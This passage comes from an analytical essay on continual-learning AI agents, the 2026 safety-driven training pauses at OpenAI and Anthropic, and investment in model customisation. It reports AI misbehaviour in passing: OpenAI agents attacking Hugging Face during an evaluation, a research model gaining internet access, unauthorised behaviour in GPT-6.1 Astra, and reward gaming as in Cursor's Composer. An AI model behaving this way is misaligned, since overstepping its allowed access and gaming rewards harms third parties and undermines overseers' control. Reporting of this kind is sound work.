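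Turning records of a product's use into training data already has some commercial value. The cloud company CoreWeave bought OpenPipe, a start-up that automated this, in September 2025, according to GeekPark. Replay also lets a firm regularly leave out false lessons and private records before training a new adapter. But the firm has to keep the original records to do this, which creates another privacy risk.

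If replay works, moving to a new base model would mainly require some computing and a fresh round of tests. That seems a weaker reason for delay than the risks of shared weights. The work would recur each time developers replace their models, so personal updates would be more worthwhile if the leading companies replaced theirs less often.

### How long the 2026 pauses lasted

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training in 2026 for safety reasons. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. The pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had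 paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI barred the models from the internet.

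| What the company held back | For how long | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, July–August | Resumed |
| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks in summer | Stricter rules for evaluations |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days in September | Resumed, without internet access |
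| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Abandoned in late September | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November | Still delayed |

The abandoned release is most directly relevant to week-long agents. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. An agent needs persistence to finish a week's work, so the same improvement can make it more capable and harder to release. OpenAI still had a successor on sale within two months.

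Anthropic's training delay was the only one still in effect. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News, so the company will lose somewhat less than six weeks of progress.

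Outsiders can't easily check these dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company kept releasing products during the autumn. But the post accepts that there probably was some delay, because Anthropic also disclosed one in its stock market listing prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

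These episodes suggest adding weeks or a few months, not years, to a forecast of release. They are only indirect evidence about continual learning, since none was caused by a model learning from its users. A pause in training can also affect products much later. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected new models soon but said the pause would affect releases further off, according to Liu's (2026) article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*.

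Safety concerns could delay release for longer. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between the power of AI and people's control over it. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* reports one of their concerns, that reinforcement learning can teach advanced models to game their rewards. An agent that kept training on customers' reactions would have many more chances to learn to do this, as Cursor's Composer did. Some staff at the two companies want to keep future models internal or stop training new ones, though neither company had announced such a policy by late November.

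OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree to cap model ability until they can monitor models better. He suggests measuring ability partly by how well a model predicts text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that gains made after pretraining can raise a model's ability without changing that measure. A model could therefore become more capable by learning from its users and still score below the cap, which is one reason Pachocki wants to combine several measures.

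### The money on the other side

An agent that learned a customer's work would become more valuable each month, and the customer would lose much of that value by switching to a competitor, so every AI company has a reason to release one early. They are also under pressure to grow. Liu reports that OpenAI's revenue rose 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed because Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter.

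However, investors don't always punish caution. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the pretraining delay, WPXI reports. This is weak evidence that investors liked the delay, because index funds also had to buy the stock that day, according to Tech Trenches.

Investors and companies are already funding tools for customising models. GeekPark gives several examples in an article favourable to Mind Lab, a Chinese company in the field. Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion within five months of its founding, and in July 2026 it released Inkling, an open model meant for users to train further. Fireworks AI, valued at $17.5 billion, can run hundreds of adapters on one base model and choose between them for each request. The software companies Rubrik and Datadog have each bought a start-up that helps firms train models after release.

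Most of this money pays for retraining that people still organise. GeekPark judged in July that no team yet had a model that could act, find the useful feedback and update its own weights, all by itself. But because of this investment, the first agents to learn a firm's work may come from companies that adapt open models, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses don't affect. Those agents would start from weaker models. Thinking Machines, for example, says Inkling is not the strongest model available, even among open ones.
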